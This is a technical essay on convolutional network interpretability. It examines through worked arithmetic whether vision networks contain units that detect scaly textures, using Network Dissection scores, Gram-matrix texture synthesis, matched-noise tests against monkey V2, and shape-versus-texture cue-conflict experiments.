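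Suppose that a unit covers half of every scaly image and 1 per cent of every other texture image. With areas counted in whole images, its score for "scaly" is:

```
overlap    120 × 0.5             =  60
union      120 + 5,520 × 0.01    = 175.2
IoU        60 / 175.2            =   0.34
```

That is more than eight times the cut-off. If p is the share of scaly images that the unit covers and q the share of other texture images, the general formula is

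IoU = p / (1 + 46q)

With q at 1 per cent, a unit passes once p reaches 5.8 per cent. At that point, 89 per cent of its active area on texture images lies on textures other than scales, because images of other textures outnumber images of scales 46 to 1.

The union in this example contains every pixel of all 120 scaly images, because texture labels in Broden apply to the whole image. If a lizard's scaly skin fills half the picture and blurred leaves fill the rest, the leaves count as scaly too. With whole-image labels, a unit that covered exactly the skin would score 0.34, and so would a unit that covered only the leaves. With pixel labels, the first would score 0.52 and the second zero. How often this happens depends on how much of each picture the texture fills, but the score alone can't distinguish a unit that detects scales from one that detects whatever tends to appear next to them.

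Responses to photographs of objects and scenes don't affect a texture score directly. The 0.5 per cent threshold gives each unit about 300 images' worth of active area, of which the unit in the example has 115 on textures. The other 185 could all be on brick walls in street scenes, and its score would still be 0.34. But these responses can affect the score indirectly by raising the threshold. If a unit responds much more strongly to faces than to scales, faces may take up all of its active area and push the threshold above its response to scales.

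### Textures, parts and objects by layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the units of an AlexNet by type of label. The network was trained to recognise places such as kitchens and forests rather than ImageNet's objects. The counts cover units for which one group of people wrote a description and another group accepted it. In a second test, raters saw 15 image patches per unit and voted on whether a label described most of them. The last two columns show how often they accepted a label for texture units.

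| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Texture | Part | Object | Human label accepted | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 68% | 26% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 53 | 0 | 22 | 81% | 58% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 13 | 109 | 83% | 42% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 72 | 17 | 127 | 81% | 54% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 23 | 16 | 114 | 96% | 39% |

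Texture units make up 42 per cent of the describable units in conv2 and 12 per cent in conv5. The middle layers contain the largest number of texture units, but they contain even more object units.

In conv3, raters accepted 83 per cent of the human descriptions of texture units but only 42 per cent of the automatic ones, so the automatic labels should be treated with caution. Many of the rejected labels probably had low scores, since only 101 of 384 units pass the cut-off in a list from the group's laboratory, MIT CSAIL, for the same layer of a place-trained AlexNet. But several published examples suggest that a texture label may also conceal a detector for local shape. In conv3 of the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the program labelled one unit "dotted", while people described it in terms of noses, and a dark nose on a pale face looks like a dot. In conv4 of the place-trained network, it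 labelled a unit "chequered" where people saw windows, which form a chequered pattern when they are in a row.

Deeper networks follow the same trend. Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on places, and found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of each. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet-152 had units for the largest number of labels, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet.

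The kind of training also affects which detectors a network develops. Networks trained without class labels, for example by adding colour to grey photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. An AlexNet trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, also had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that conv5 units start as texture detectors and later become object detectors.

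They also retrained the ImageNet AlexNet on places and tracked how the units' labels changed. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their label. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new labels named things with a similar shape in 47 cases and a similar texture in 31. One unit's label changed from white dogs to "crystalline" and then to waterfalls. Changes like these suggest that a unit's label partly reflects which images contain the pattern the unit responds to.

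### Looking for "scaly" in the unit lists

MIT CSAIL has published lists of the best label and score for each unit in a layer. In conv3 of an AlexNet trained on both ImageNet and Places, 110 of 384 units pass the cut-off, and 68 of these have texture labels. "Perforated" comes up most often, with ten units above the cut-off and one just below it. The highest score is 0.21, for a "zigzagged" unit. Unit 247 is labelled "honeycombed", with a score of 0.09. No unit in the layer has "scaly" as its best label, even below the cut-off.

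The table adds lists for four other layers. The networks trained on sound and motion learned without class labels.

| Training data | Layer | Units that pass | Of these, texture | Best "honeycombed" unit | Best "scaly" unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | conv1 | 13 of 96 | 6 | none | none |
| ImageNet and Places | conv3 | 110 of 384 | 68 | 0.09 | none |
| Places | conv5 | 99 of 256 | 36 | 0.07 | none |
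| Sound | conv5 | 48 of 256 | 37 | none | 0.02 |
| Motion | conv5 | 60 of 256 | 40 | none | 0.02 |

The conv1 list for MIT CSAIL's ImageNet-trained AlexNet is weak evidence about scales, because each conv1 filter is only 11 pixels across. The list has six texture units, five labelled "veined" and one labelled "frilly". Bau and colleagues also show examples from the network's higher layers, which include "woven", "banded", "grid", "dotted" and "swirly" units but none for scales.

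"Scaly" does appear as the best label for one unit in each of the networks trained on sound and motion. Both units score 0.02, close to what a unit with no preference among textures could reach. If a unit's whole allowance of 300 images fell within the texture collection and was spread evenly, the unit would cover 5.3 per cent of every picture. By the formula above, it would score 0.015 for "scaly", which rounds to 0.02. These two units are therefore very weak evidence that networks learn about scales without class labels.

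### Do the filters lack scales, or do the labels hide them?

The lists show only the best label for each unit, so they can hide a strong response to scales. For example, a unit that covers 10 per cent of every honeycombed image, 9 per cent of every scaly image and no other texture would score 0.09 for "honeycombed" and 0.08 for "scaly". The list would show it as "honeycombed, 0.09", like unit 247, and omit its score for scales, even though that score is twice the cut-off.

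Several of the 47 labels compete with "scaly" in this way. "Honeycombed", "meshed", "studded" and "cracked" all describe surfaces divided into cells by dark lines or made up of many small bumps. "Scaly" may also be harder to match than most labels. Stripes look similar at any size, but within a filter's fixed receptive field, a close-up of a few large fish scales has little in common with a distant view of a snake. If a network had one filter for large scales and one for small ones, each would respond to only some of the 120 images.

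On the other hand, the method treats all textures alike, and it found units for 21 other texture labels in the same layer. If a conv3 unit responded to most scaly images and to little else, "scaly" would almost certainly have been its best label. So the list is good evidence against a dedicated, general scale detector in that network, but it provides almost no evidence about filters that respond to scales along with related patterns.

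The result also may not hold for a network trained only on ImageNet. The combined ImageNet and Places training set has about 2.8 million images, so the 45,000 reptile pictures make up 1.6 per cent of it, compared with 3.5 per cent of ImageNet alone. A filter that helps to tell reptiles apart reduces the training error less when reptiles are a smaller share of the images.

The lists leave out the scores for "scaly", which would settle much of this. Anyone could get them by running the public code on an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and sorting all units in conv3 to conv5 by their score for that label. If the best units scored 0.08 and had "honeycombed" or "meshed" as their first label, the gap would come from the label set, whereas a best score of 0.02 would mean that it came from the filters. I expect something closer to the first result because the conv3 list contains many cell-like patterns.

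### Descriptions in words

A fixed list of 47 adjectives can't produce a phrase like "scaled skin". MILAN, a system that Evan Hernandez and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2022, writes free descriptions instead. It takes the image regions that excite a unit most and passes them to a captioning model, which learned from descriptions that people had written for such regions. It then looks for a phrase d that is likely for these regions E but unlikely in general. In its simplest form, the score is

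log p(d | E) − log p(d)

The second term keeps the system from labelling every unit "animals" or "objects", but it also favours specific phrases. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 20 per cent for a unit's regions and "scaled skin" 5 per cent. Across all units, the probabilities are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. "Animals" is then twice as likely as usual and "scaled skin" 50 times as likely, so "scaled skin" scores higher despite its lower probability for the unit. MILAN gives the second term an adjustable weight to limit this effect.

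CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng also introduced in 2022, needs no labelled regions. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image. CLIP-Dissect scores how well each word on a list fits each photograph in a large set, then picks the word whose pattern of scores best matches the unit's activations. The list can be any length, but the method compares whole photographs. "Snake", "reptile" and "scales" fit nearly the same photographs, so small differences in CLIP's scores can determine which word it picks.

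In MAIA, an MIT system from 2024, a vision-language model proposes a description of a unit, generates or edits images to test it, and revises the description based on the unit's response. In principle, MAIA could edit an image of a snake to give it smooth skin and check whether the activation falls. Neither MILAN nor CLIP-Dissect runs this kind of test.

Researchers score descriptions by comparing them with what people wrote, or by testing the method on last-layer units, whose class names they already know. They can also collect or generate images that match the description and check whether these excite the unit more than other images do. Each score can miss an error. A unit that responds to every animal gets a perfect score for "scaled skin" if the score measures only how many pictures of scaled skin excite it. A unit for snakes gets a perfect score for "animal" if the score measures only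 how many of its top images fit the description. In 2025, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng made large changes to the labels behind common scores and found that many of the scores barely changed.

### Hit rates and false alarms

The same problem affects older claims about single units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed 233 units in conv5 and nearly 5,000 in the next two layers.

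One measure, precision, takes the 60 images that activate a unit most and gives the share that belong to the same class. Earlier work called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75 per cent. If 50 of the 60 images show king snakes, the unit's precision is 83 per cent, so it qualifies. But each class has about 720 correctly classified images, so those 50 are only 7 per cent of the king snakes, and the unit might not respond to any of the others.

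Another measure compares the unit's mean activation for a class, μ_A, with its mean for all other images, μ_B:

(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B)

Suppose a unit's response is 10 for one in ten king snake images, 10 for one in a hundred other images, and 0 for the rest. The mean responses are 1 and 0.1, so the measure is 0.82, which looks highly selective. Yet the unit does not respond to 90 per cent of the king snake images, and it responds strongly to about 7,200 images of other things and only 72 of king snakes.

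Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of images in a class that activate a unit above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which for the unit above is 0.09. They found that even the most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. The same was true of units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors. They conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers.

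This conclusion weakens the case for the name "snake detector" more than for "scale detector". A good filter for scales should respond to all 35 reptile classes, so a test that counts only king snakes as hits would treat its responses to lizards and crocodiles as false alarms. A fair test for scales would use the texture label. Measured by area, the unit that barely passed Network Dissection's cut-off has a hit rate of 5.8 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which gives an informedness of 0.05. The unit that covered half of every scaly image has an informedness of 0.49. Both would appear as "scaly" detectors, which is a good reason to publish hit rates along with IoU.

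### Scales across several filters

Low hit rates are what one would expect if several filters share the work. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested how much a network's representation of a concept gains from combining filters. For each Broden label, they averaged every filter's activations over the image and trained a classifier on the averages:

probability = σ(b + Σ wₖ · āₖ)

Here āₖ is the average activation of filter k, wₖ is its learned weight, b is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They then kept only the filters with the largest weights, retrained the classifier and measured how accuracy changed with the number of filters.

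Combinations of filters did better on average than the best single filter, starting in conv1. Even for colours, the gain was as much as fourfold for some labels. In conv5 of AlexNet, accuracy for most types of label levelled off by about 50 filters, a fifth of the layer. For scenes, 15 were nearly enough. Fong and Vedaldi also tested how well filters could outline a concept in an image. Eight filters gave the best results for parts and materials, and 16 for objects. They left textures out of this test because Broden doesn't mark where in an image a texture is.

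Fifty filters is an average for a whole category, so "scaly" might need five or a hundred. The network's later layers also may not combine the filters the way the classifier does, which is a limitation of any classifier trained on a layer's activations.

Bau and colleagues found that single filters match human labels much better than random mixtures of filters do. When they replaced the 256 units of conv5 in a place-trained AlexNet with random mixtures of those units, the number of different labels that passed the cut-off fell by 80 per cent, even though the mixtures carried exactly the same information. Mixtures chosen for a particular label match it better than single filters do.

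Methods for recognising textures treat a layer as a filter bank, a set of filters whose responses matter only together. FV-CNN, a 2015 method, combines the responses of all filters at each place in an image into one list of numbers and ignores where each list came from. It sorts the lists into typical patterns and records how far, on average, they deviate from each pattern. A simple classifier then uses these deviations to assign the texture label.

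FV-CNN clearly beat earlier methods on texture collections. It also reached 81.1 per cent on a set of indoor scenes, where the previous best was 70.8 per cent. It did as well with filters trained on ImageNet's objects as with filters trained on scenes. A convolutional layer's responses therefore carry a great deal of information about texture even when their positions are discarded. This makes the pooled statistics of a whole layer a more promising place to look for sensitivity to scales than any one filter.

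## Synthetic textures and matched noise

Building a new image from a layer's pooled statistics alone can show how much information they contain. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) did this with VGG-19 in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They recorded the network's responses to a photograph of a texture, discarded all information about position and searched for another image with the same statistics. For complex natural textures, the best results were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

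### A Gram matrix for two filters

The statistics are the Gram matrices introduced earlier, one for each layer, in which G(i, j) is the product of two filters' activations summed over all places. Suppose that a layer has two filters and its maps have four places in a row. Filter A responds to the curved rim of a scale, and filter B responds to the dark gap beside it. Four images could give these activations:

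```
             A          B          G(A,A)   G(B,B)   G(A,B)
original     2 0 2 0    2 0 2 0      8        8        8
shifted      0 2 0 2    0 2 0 2      8        8        8
bunched      2 2 0 0    2 2 0 0      8        8        8
separated    2 0 2 0    0 2 0 2      8        8        0
```

Each filter is equally active in all four images. G(A, B) is 8 when rims and gaps occur in the same places and 0 when they never coincide. Neither shifting the pattern nor bunching the scales at one end changes any entry of G.

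To compare the original with a new image, Gatys and colleagues add up the squared differences between their two matrices, G and Ĝ, in each layer:

E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ (G(i, j) − Ĝ(i, j))²

Here N is the number of filters and M the number of places. In the example, N is 2 and M is 4, so the separated image has an error of 128/256 = 0.5, and the shifted and bunched images have an error of zero. The total loss is a weighted sum over the layers,

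L = Σ wₗ · Eₗ

with a weight of 1 for layers up to a chosen depth and 0 for deeper ones. The search works as in feature visualization, starting from white noise and adjusting the pixels step by step, but it lowers L instead of raising an activation. (Adding a term that preserves the layout of a second photograph gives style transfer, the source of cue-conflict images.)

### What deeper layers add

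When Gatys and colleagues matched only the first layer, the images had little structure and looked much like noise with the right mix of coarse and fine detail. Matching each further group of layers added larger structures. The table gives the receptive field of the deepest layer matched, calculated with the formula from the first section, and the number of 8-pixel scales that fit across it.

| Deepest layer matched | Receptive field (pixels) | Whole scales across |
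|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 3 | 0 |
| pool1 | 6 | 0 |
| pool2 | 16 | 2 |
| pool3 | 52 | 6 |
| pool4 | 124 | 15 |

Matching layers beyond pool4 did not improve the textures. When the source was a photograph of an object, the new image kept local patches but scrambled their arrangement. Matching deeper layers preserved larger patches. A photograph of a snake might become stretches of scaly skin with an eye somewhere among them.

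The method sometimes fails on very regular, man-made structures, such as Gatys and colleagues' example of brick walls. The bunched image above suggests why. A deeper filter that spans several scales can respond differently to even and uneven spacing, so matching deeper layers helps keep the spacing even over short distances. But nothing keeps rows aligned across the whole image. Scales in staggered rows are laid out much like bricks and should cause the same problem, although the natural variation in an animal's scales would make errors harder to notice.

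One remedy is to also multiply each map by a shifted copy of itself. With a shift of two places, filter A gives 4 for the original and 0 for the bunched image. *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation* (Berger and Memisevic, 2016) extended the method in this way.

### Joint information and single filters

Successful synthesis shows that the filters together carry enough information to reproduce a texture. The same filters can reproduce many textures, so a convincing patch of synthetic snakeskin is no evidence that any one filter responds specifically to scales.

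In 2000, Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli synthesized textures with hand-designed filters that respond to edges of various sizes and directions, plus a carefully chosen set of statistics about those responses. Their model reproduces a wide range of textures without a filter that detects any particular one, though its results are less convincing than VGG-19's.

Training matters for VGG-19, since texture synthesis failed when Gatys and colleagues gave the network random weights. Architecture also matters, as a network closely related to AlexNet produced poorer textures overlaid with a grid. The researchers attribute this to its larger receptive fields and strides.

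They also trained a simple classifier to recognise ImageNet's objects from the Gram matrices alone. Using matrices from the last pooling layer, it included the right class among its five best guesses 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. This doesn't establish that texture is enough to recognise objects, because a receptive field in that layer is 268 pixels wide and the images were only 224. A filter there could respond to the whole outline of a crocodile, and the Gram matrix would keep that response while discarding its position. BagNets are a cleaner test of what a network can do without global shape, because they limit the size of the image patches it can use.

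### Do Gram matrices group textures as people do?

If Gram matrices capture what people see as texture, photographs that people call scaly should have similar matrices. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues tested this in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (April 2026), using the Describable Textures Dataset and 12 networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception v3, two VGGs, three DenseNets and five ResNets.

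For five layers in each network, they computed every photograph's Gram matrix and the distance between each pair of photographs. A clustering program without access to the labels then merged similar photographs until 47 groups remained, as many as there are labels. To score the groups, they used mutual information, the amount by which knowing a photograph's group reduces uncertainty about its label:

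I = H(label) − H(label | group)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With 47 equally common labels, a perfect grouping would score log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The best layers reached about 2.7 bits, which is roughly like narrowing 47 labels to seven. Deeper layers scored higher in most networks.

So the matrices reflect human categories only in part. But clustering groups photographs by whatever differs most between them, which may be colour or contrast, whereas a classifier trained on the labels can learn which differences matter. The 2.7 bits are therefore closer to a lower limit on the texture information in these layers. The labels are also only an indirect measure of perceived similarity, because photographs with the same label can look quite different. The score covers all 47 labels together, so the result for "scaly" alone could be well above or below average.

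The "misalignment" in the title refers to a second result. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues compared each network's best score with its results on Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how closely networks match brain recordings and human behaviour in object recognition. The correlations ranged from −0.26 to −0.03, and none was statistically significant. With 12 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

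In a July 2026 follow-up, *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, De Paolis, Baroni and colleagues showed 51 participants three grey textures for 200 milliseconds and asked which was the odd one out. The textures were photographs and three kinds of synthetic version: those of Gatys and colleagues, those of Portilla and Simoncelli, and a kind made of black and white squares. Participants found the first two kinds hard to tell from photographs but easily spotted the third. Their accuracy correlated strongly with how similar the four kinds of texture were in three vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. It did not correlate significantly with the similarities in VGG-19, the only convolutional network in the study.

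The researchers think architecture explains the difference, but the evidence for this is thin. Four kinds of texture form only six pairs, so each correlation rests on six points. The main text also describes averaging the transformers' activations over the image, but doesn't describe this step for VGG-19. If VGG-19's activations were instead compared position by position, a synthetic texture would differ from its source just because its details are in different places. That would explain why VGG-19's responses to photographs and to Gatys and colleagues' versions hardly predicted each other, even though the method creates those versions by matching VGG-19's own Gram matrices.

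### Noise with the same frequencies

Single filters require a different test, because a filter that responds strongly to scales may respond to any fine detail. Neuroscientists control for this by using a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a width, a direction, a strength and a phase, which is the position of its crests. They keep the strengths and randomize the phases. As *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* explains, the resulting noise has the same average orientation and frequency content as the texture but lacks its higher-order statistics. Contours disappear because they depend on the crests of many waves lining up.

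The modulation index compares a unit's response to the texture with its response to the noise:

M = (r_texture − r_noise) / (r_texture + r_noise)

A unit whose response is 6 to the texture and 4 to the noise has an index of 0.2. The index is 0 if a unit responds equally to both and 1 if it responds only to the texture.

The two-filter example shows how a unit can have a positive index. The separated image is a crude stand-in for matched noise, because filters A and B are each as active as before but no longer in the same places. A next-layer unit that responds only where the responses of A and B add up to more than 3 will respond at two places in the original and nowhere in the separated image, so its index is 1.

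A plain edge filter should score about zero or slightly less. Before rectification, its average squared output depends only on the strengths of the waves that make up the image, which are the same in the texture and its matched noise. But the texture concentrates the output at a few contours, while the noise spreads it out, which can make the texture's average output lower. For example, outputs of 4, 0, 0, 0 for the texture and 2, 2, 2, 2 for the noise have the same sum of squares but averages of 1 and 2, which gives an index of (1 − 2)/(1 + 2) = −0.33.

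The spacing of a regular pattern of scales is part of its frequency content, so the matched noise largely keeps the spacing but loses the shape of each scale. The modulation index should therefore be near zero for a unit that responds only to the spacing and above zero for one that responds to the rims. Cadena and colleagues' shift index can't separate these two cases. A low modulation index doesn't prove that a unit ignores scales, because the unit may still respond to their spacing.

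### AlexNet and monkey cortex

In 2013, Jeremy Freeman and colleagues used this control to compare V1, the first area of the macaque visual cortex, with V2, which receives most of its input from V1. V2 neurons responded more strongly to natural-looking textures than to matched noise, with an average index of about 0.12, while the average in V1 was about 0.00.

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*, ran the same test on a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used 225 noise images and 225 synthetic textures. Portilla and Simoncelli's method had produced the textures, 15 from each of 15 texture photographs. The researchers halved the stride of the first layer to bring the growth of the receptive fields closer to the monkey's, and left out the filters that mainly respond to colour.

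The average index was −0.04 in the first layer and 0.18 in the second. A unit with an index of 0.18 responds 44 per cent more strongly to the texture than to the noise, compared with 27 per cent for an index of 0.12. A later version of the study, *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* (Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz, 2020), reports that 11 per cent of first-layer units and 94 per cent of second-layer units had a positive index. With random weights in the second layer, that layer's average fell to 0.05, and with random weights in both layers it was 0.01, so most of the preference for natural structure came from training.

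For each of the five layers, the 2018 study also selected the 103 units that together came closest to the 103 V2 neurons. The error in the table is the distance between the two groups' average indices across the 15 textures, so an error of 0.22 means a typical difference of about 0.06 per texture. The last column, from the 2020 version, shows how closely randomly chosen AlexNet units matched V2's ranking of the 15 textures.

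| Layer | Error, AlexNet | Error, VGG-16 | Rank correlation, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.21 | −0.12 |

Layer 4 resembles V2 most by the first measure, but only layer 2 resembles it at all by the last. The low errors in higher layers show that some of their units behave like V2 neurons, but not that the layers as a whole do.

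In VGG-16 (where each "layer" is a block that ends in pooling), the big improvement comes one layer later than in AlexNet. Laskar and colleagues attribute this to receptive field size, which is 39 pixels in AlexNet's second layer, 16 in VGG-16's second and 44 in its third. A unit probably has to cover several elements of a texture to respond to how they are arranged.

Later work partly supports the comparison with V2. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2024), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, trained the first two layers of an AlexNet separately and without class labels. This network ranked the 15 textures much as V2 does, with a correlation of 0.90. Two AlexNets trained on ImageNet's labels, one of them also trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors, reached only 0.56 and 0.58. V2-like texture sensitivity therefore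 doesn't require learning to name objects, and that may not be the best way to get it.

Texture sensitivity may not require learned texture filters. In *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, model V2 cells can become sensitive to texture by summing inputs from V1 cells. A positive index means that a unit responds more to a texture than to its matched noise. The unit is therefore sensitive to more than frequency content, but it could be responding to any arrangement of contours missing from the noise.

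Frequency content alone can also help identify a texture. Parthasarathy and Simoncelli (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning of a Biologically-Inspired Visual Texture Model*, trained the second stage of a small network on photographs of textures, and its responses distinguished 11 kinds of material with 67.4 per cent accuracy. When they trained the second stage on phase-scrambled versions instead, accuracy on normal photographs was still 51.5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent for guessing, and some materials remained easy to recognise. A network could similarly tell some snakes from smooth-skinned animals by the amount of fine detail, without detecting the shape of a scale.

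These averages don't show whether a unit prefers scales to other textures. One could test this by making textures and matched noise for all 47 labels in the Describable Textures Dataset and computing each unit's index for every label. A unit that scored 0.5 for "scaly" and 0.1 for "honeycombed", "meshed" and the rest would be a good candidate for a scale detector, whereas one that scored 0.5 for every label would be responding to contours in general.

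### Units that prefer blur

Some units respond more strongly to blurred shapes than to sharp ones. Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, tested AlexNet with 362 bright shapes on a darker background at seven levels of blur. In conv2, 62 per cent of the 256 units gave their highest response to a sharp shape, 28 per cent to an intermediate level of blur and 10 per cent to the strongest blur.

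A unit's highest response can come from a single unusual shape, so the researchers also set a strict criterion. A unit passed if its average response at its best intermediate level of blur was higher than its response to every sharp shape and every shape at maximum blur. With small shapes, 2.7 per cent of units in conv2 (seven units), 11 per cent in conv3 and 9 per cent in conv4 passed.

Unit 118 in conv2 is the clearest case. Its output before rectification was negative for every sharp shape. Entezari and Bair then searched about 36 million patches of photographs and found that out-of-focus backgrounds excited it most and regular, fine textures suppressed it most. Small, sharply focused scales would probably suppress it too. Such a unit can still help a network recognise texture, because a lack of activation rules out a smooth surface, but no method based only on high activations would connect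 it with scales.

A unit that responds more strongly to blurred shapes than to sharp ones does not necessarily do the same for photographs. Unit 52 in conv3 passed the strict test, yet the photographs that activated it most showed large areas of fur, which is a texture. The shapes have flat interiors, so blurring them changes only their edges, and a unit that responds less to hard edges may still respond strongly to soft, hairy surfaces.

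Entezari and Bair also found units that respond to a boundary between blur and sharp detail. Unit 41 in conv2 responds most when the upper right of its receptive field contains fine texture and the lower left is blurred or blank, and the reverse arrangement suppresses it. The researchers looked through the patches for all 256 units in the layer and judged that 36 mainly detect such boundaries and another 16 do so to a lesser extent. They had no numerical criterion, so the counts are rough. In a photograph of a lizard in front of out-of-focus leaves, these units would respond along the animal's edge. Smoothing away its scales would weaken their response, even though they mark part of its outline.

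## Images with the shape of one class and the texture of another

Because some units respond to both texture and outline, it is hard to tell from a network's units which of the two determines its answer. Another approach is to give the whole classifier a picture with the shape of one class and the texture of another, and see which class it picks. Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2018. Their first example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. The table shows ResNet-50's three highest-rated classes for this picture and for the two photographs used to make it.

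| Picture | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant skin | Indian elephant, 81.4% | indri, 10.3% | black swan, 8.2% |
| Cat | tabby cat, 71.1% | grey fox, 17.3% | Siamese cat, 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant, 63.9% | indri, 26.4% | black swan, 9.6% |

People still see a cat in the combined picture. The network's top three classes are the same as for the skin alone, in the same order, and all the other classes, including every cat, share about 0.1 per cent of the probability. The second and third classes are odd, because neither an indri (a furry black-and-white lemur) nor a black swan has wrinkled skin. The network may be responding partly to dark colouring.

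### How the images are made

Style transfer, which Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends their method of texture synthesis. It adjusts an image step by step to lower

L = α · L_content + β · L_style

L_content measures how much the image's activations in a deep layer of VGG-19 differ from the cat photograph's at each position, so lowering it keeps the ears and eyes where they were. L_style measures how much the image's Gram matrices, which don't record position, differ from those of the elephant skin. The numbers α and β set how much each term counts, but they don't determine how recognisable the cat or the elephant is in the result. Kim and colleagues show images in which elephant skin hides a keyboard and a texture of clocks hides a bear.

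Geirhos and colleagues used 16 classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). For each class they collected ten photographs of the object on a white background and three of its texture, which makes 160 shape sources and 48 texture sources. The animal textures are usually close-ups of skin or fur. Many of the textures for man-made things show one object repeated, like the bottle texture mentioned earlier.

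The researchers made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible images, with five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. In 16 of these pairings the two classes are the same, so 80 images contain no conflict and the score uses the other 1,200.

None of the classes is a reptile, fish or coral, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about scales. The closest textures it includes are fur, feathers and elephant skin.

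### People and four networks

Ten people classified all 1,280 images. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 and a noise pattern for 200. The noise limited further processing in the brain, to make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

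For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's classes into the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat". If n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
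| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks preferred texture, but AlexNet was much closer to an even split than to VGG-16.

Other people and the same networks also classified images without a conflict, and both recognised almost all of the original objects, greyscale versions of them and the texture photographs. The networks did well partly because Geirhos and colleagues had replaced any object or texture photograph that one of the four networks got wrong. The conflict images therefore contain only textures that the networks could already recognise in the texture photographs.

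The networks did much worse than people at classifying objects filled in black to make silhouettes, and the gap was larger still for line drawings of the objects' edges. The missing texture could explain this, but so could the networks' training on photographs, which gave them no experience of silhouettes or line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues recognised this problem and turned to conflict images because they look more like photographs.

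### Contours in the texture

Burgert and colleagues object that the texture in these images also includes colour and pieces of shape. For example, the "chair texture" on a boat still contains recognisable contours of chairs.

The way style transfer works makes this likely. The standard version matches Gram matrices up to VGG-19's layer conv5_1, where a receptive field is 156 pixels wide. The images are 224 pixels wide, so a filter in that layer can respond to most of a chair. As in texture synthesis, large pieces of the chair can reappear elsewhere in the picture.

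Kim and colleagues looked for such leaks by comparing the networks' accuracy across classes. If the conflict images preserve shape well, the classes that networks easily recognise by shape in those images should also be easy to recognise from silhouettes and edges. This held for edges but not for silhouettes, so the images seem to convey local contours better than whole outlines. Accuracy by texture was also related to accuracy by shape, as leaked contours would cause. But some classes may be easy to recognise by any cue, so this evidence is only suggestive.

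The objection is stronger for bottles and chairs than for elephant skin. Of the 16 classes, 11 are man-made objects and five are animals. Geirhos and colleagues published their images and data, so anyone could calculate the score separately for the two groups. If the networks classified by texture just as often when the texture came from an animal, pieces of chairs and clocks could not be the main explanation. Colour would need a separate test, such as greyscale versions of the conflict images.

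### Texture in the background

Style transfer applies the texture to the whole image, so the wall behind the cat has elephant skin too. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favors the texture class, because networks add up local evidence from across the image.

A rough calculation shows how large the advantage could be. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 places, and the network averages over all 49 before choosing a class. Let the cat cover 20 of them. Each place on the cat adds 3 points for "cat" because of its shape and 2 for "elephant" because of its texture, and each textured place in the background adds another 2 for "elephant":

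```
                           cat             elephant
texture everywhere         20 × 3 = 60     49 × 2 = 98
texture on the cat only    20 × 3 = 60     20 × 2 = 40
```

The answer changes from elephant to cat, although on the cat itself shape counted for more than texture all along.

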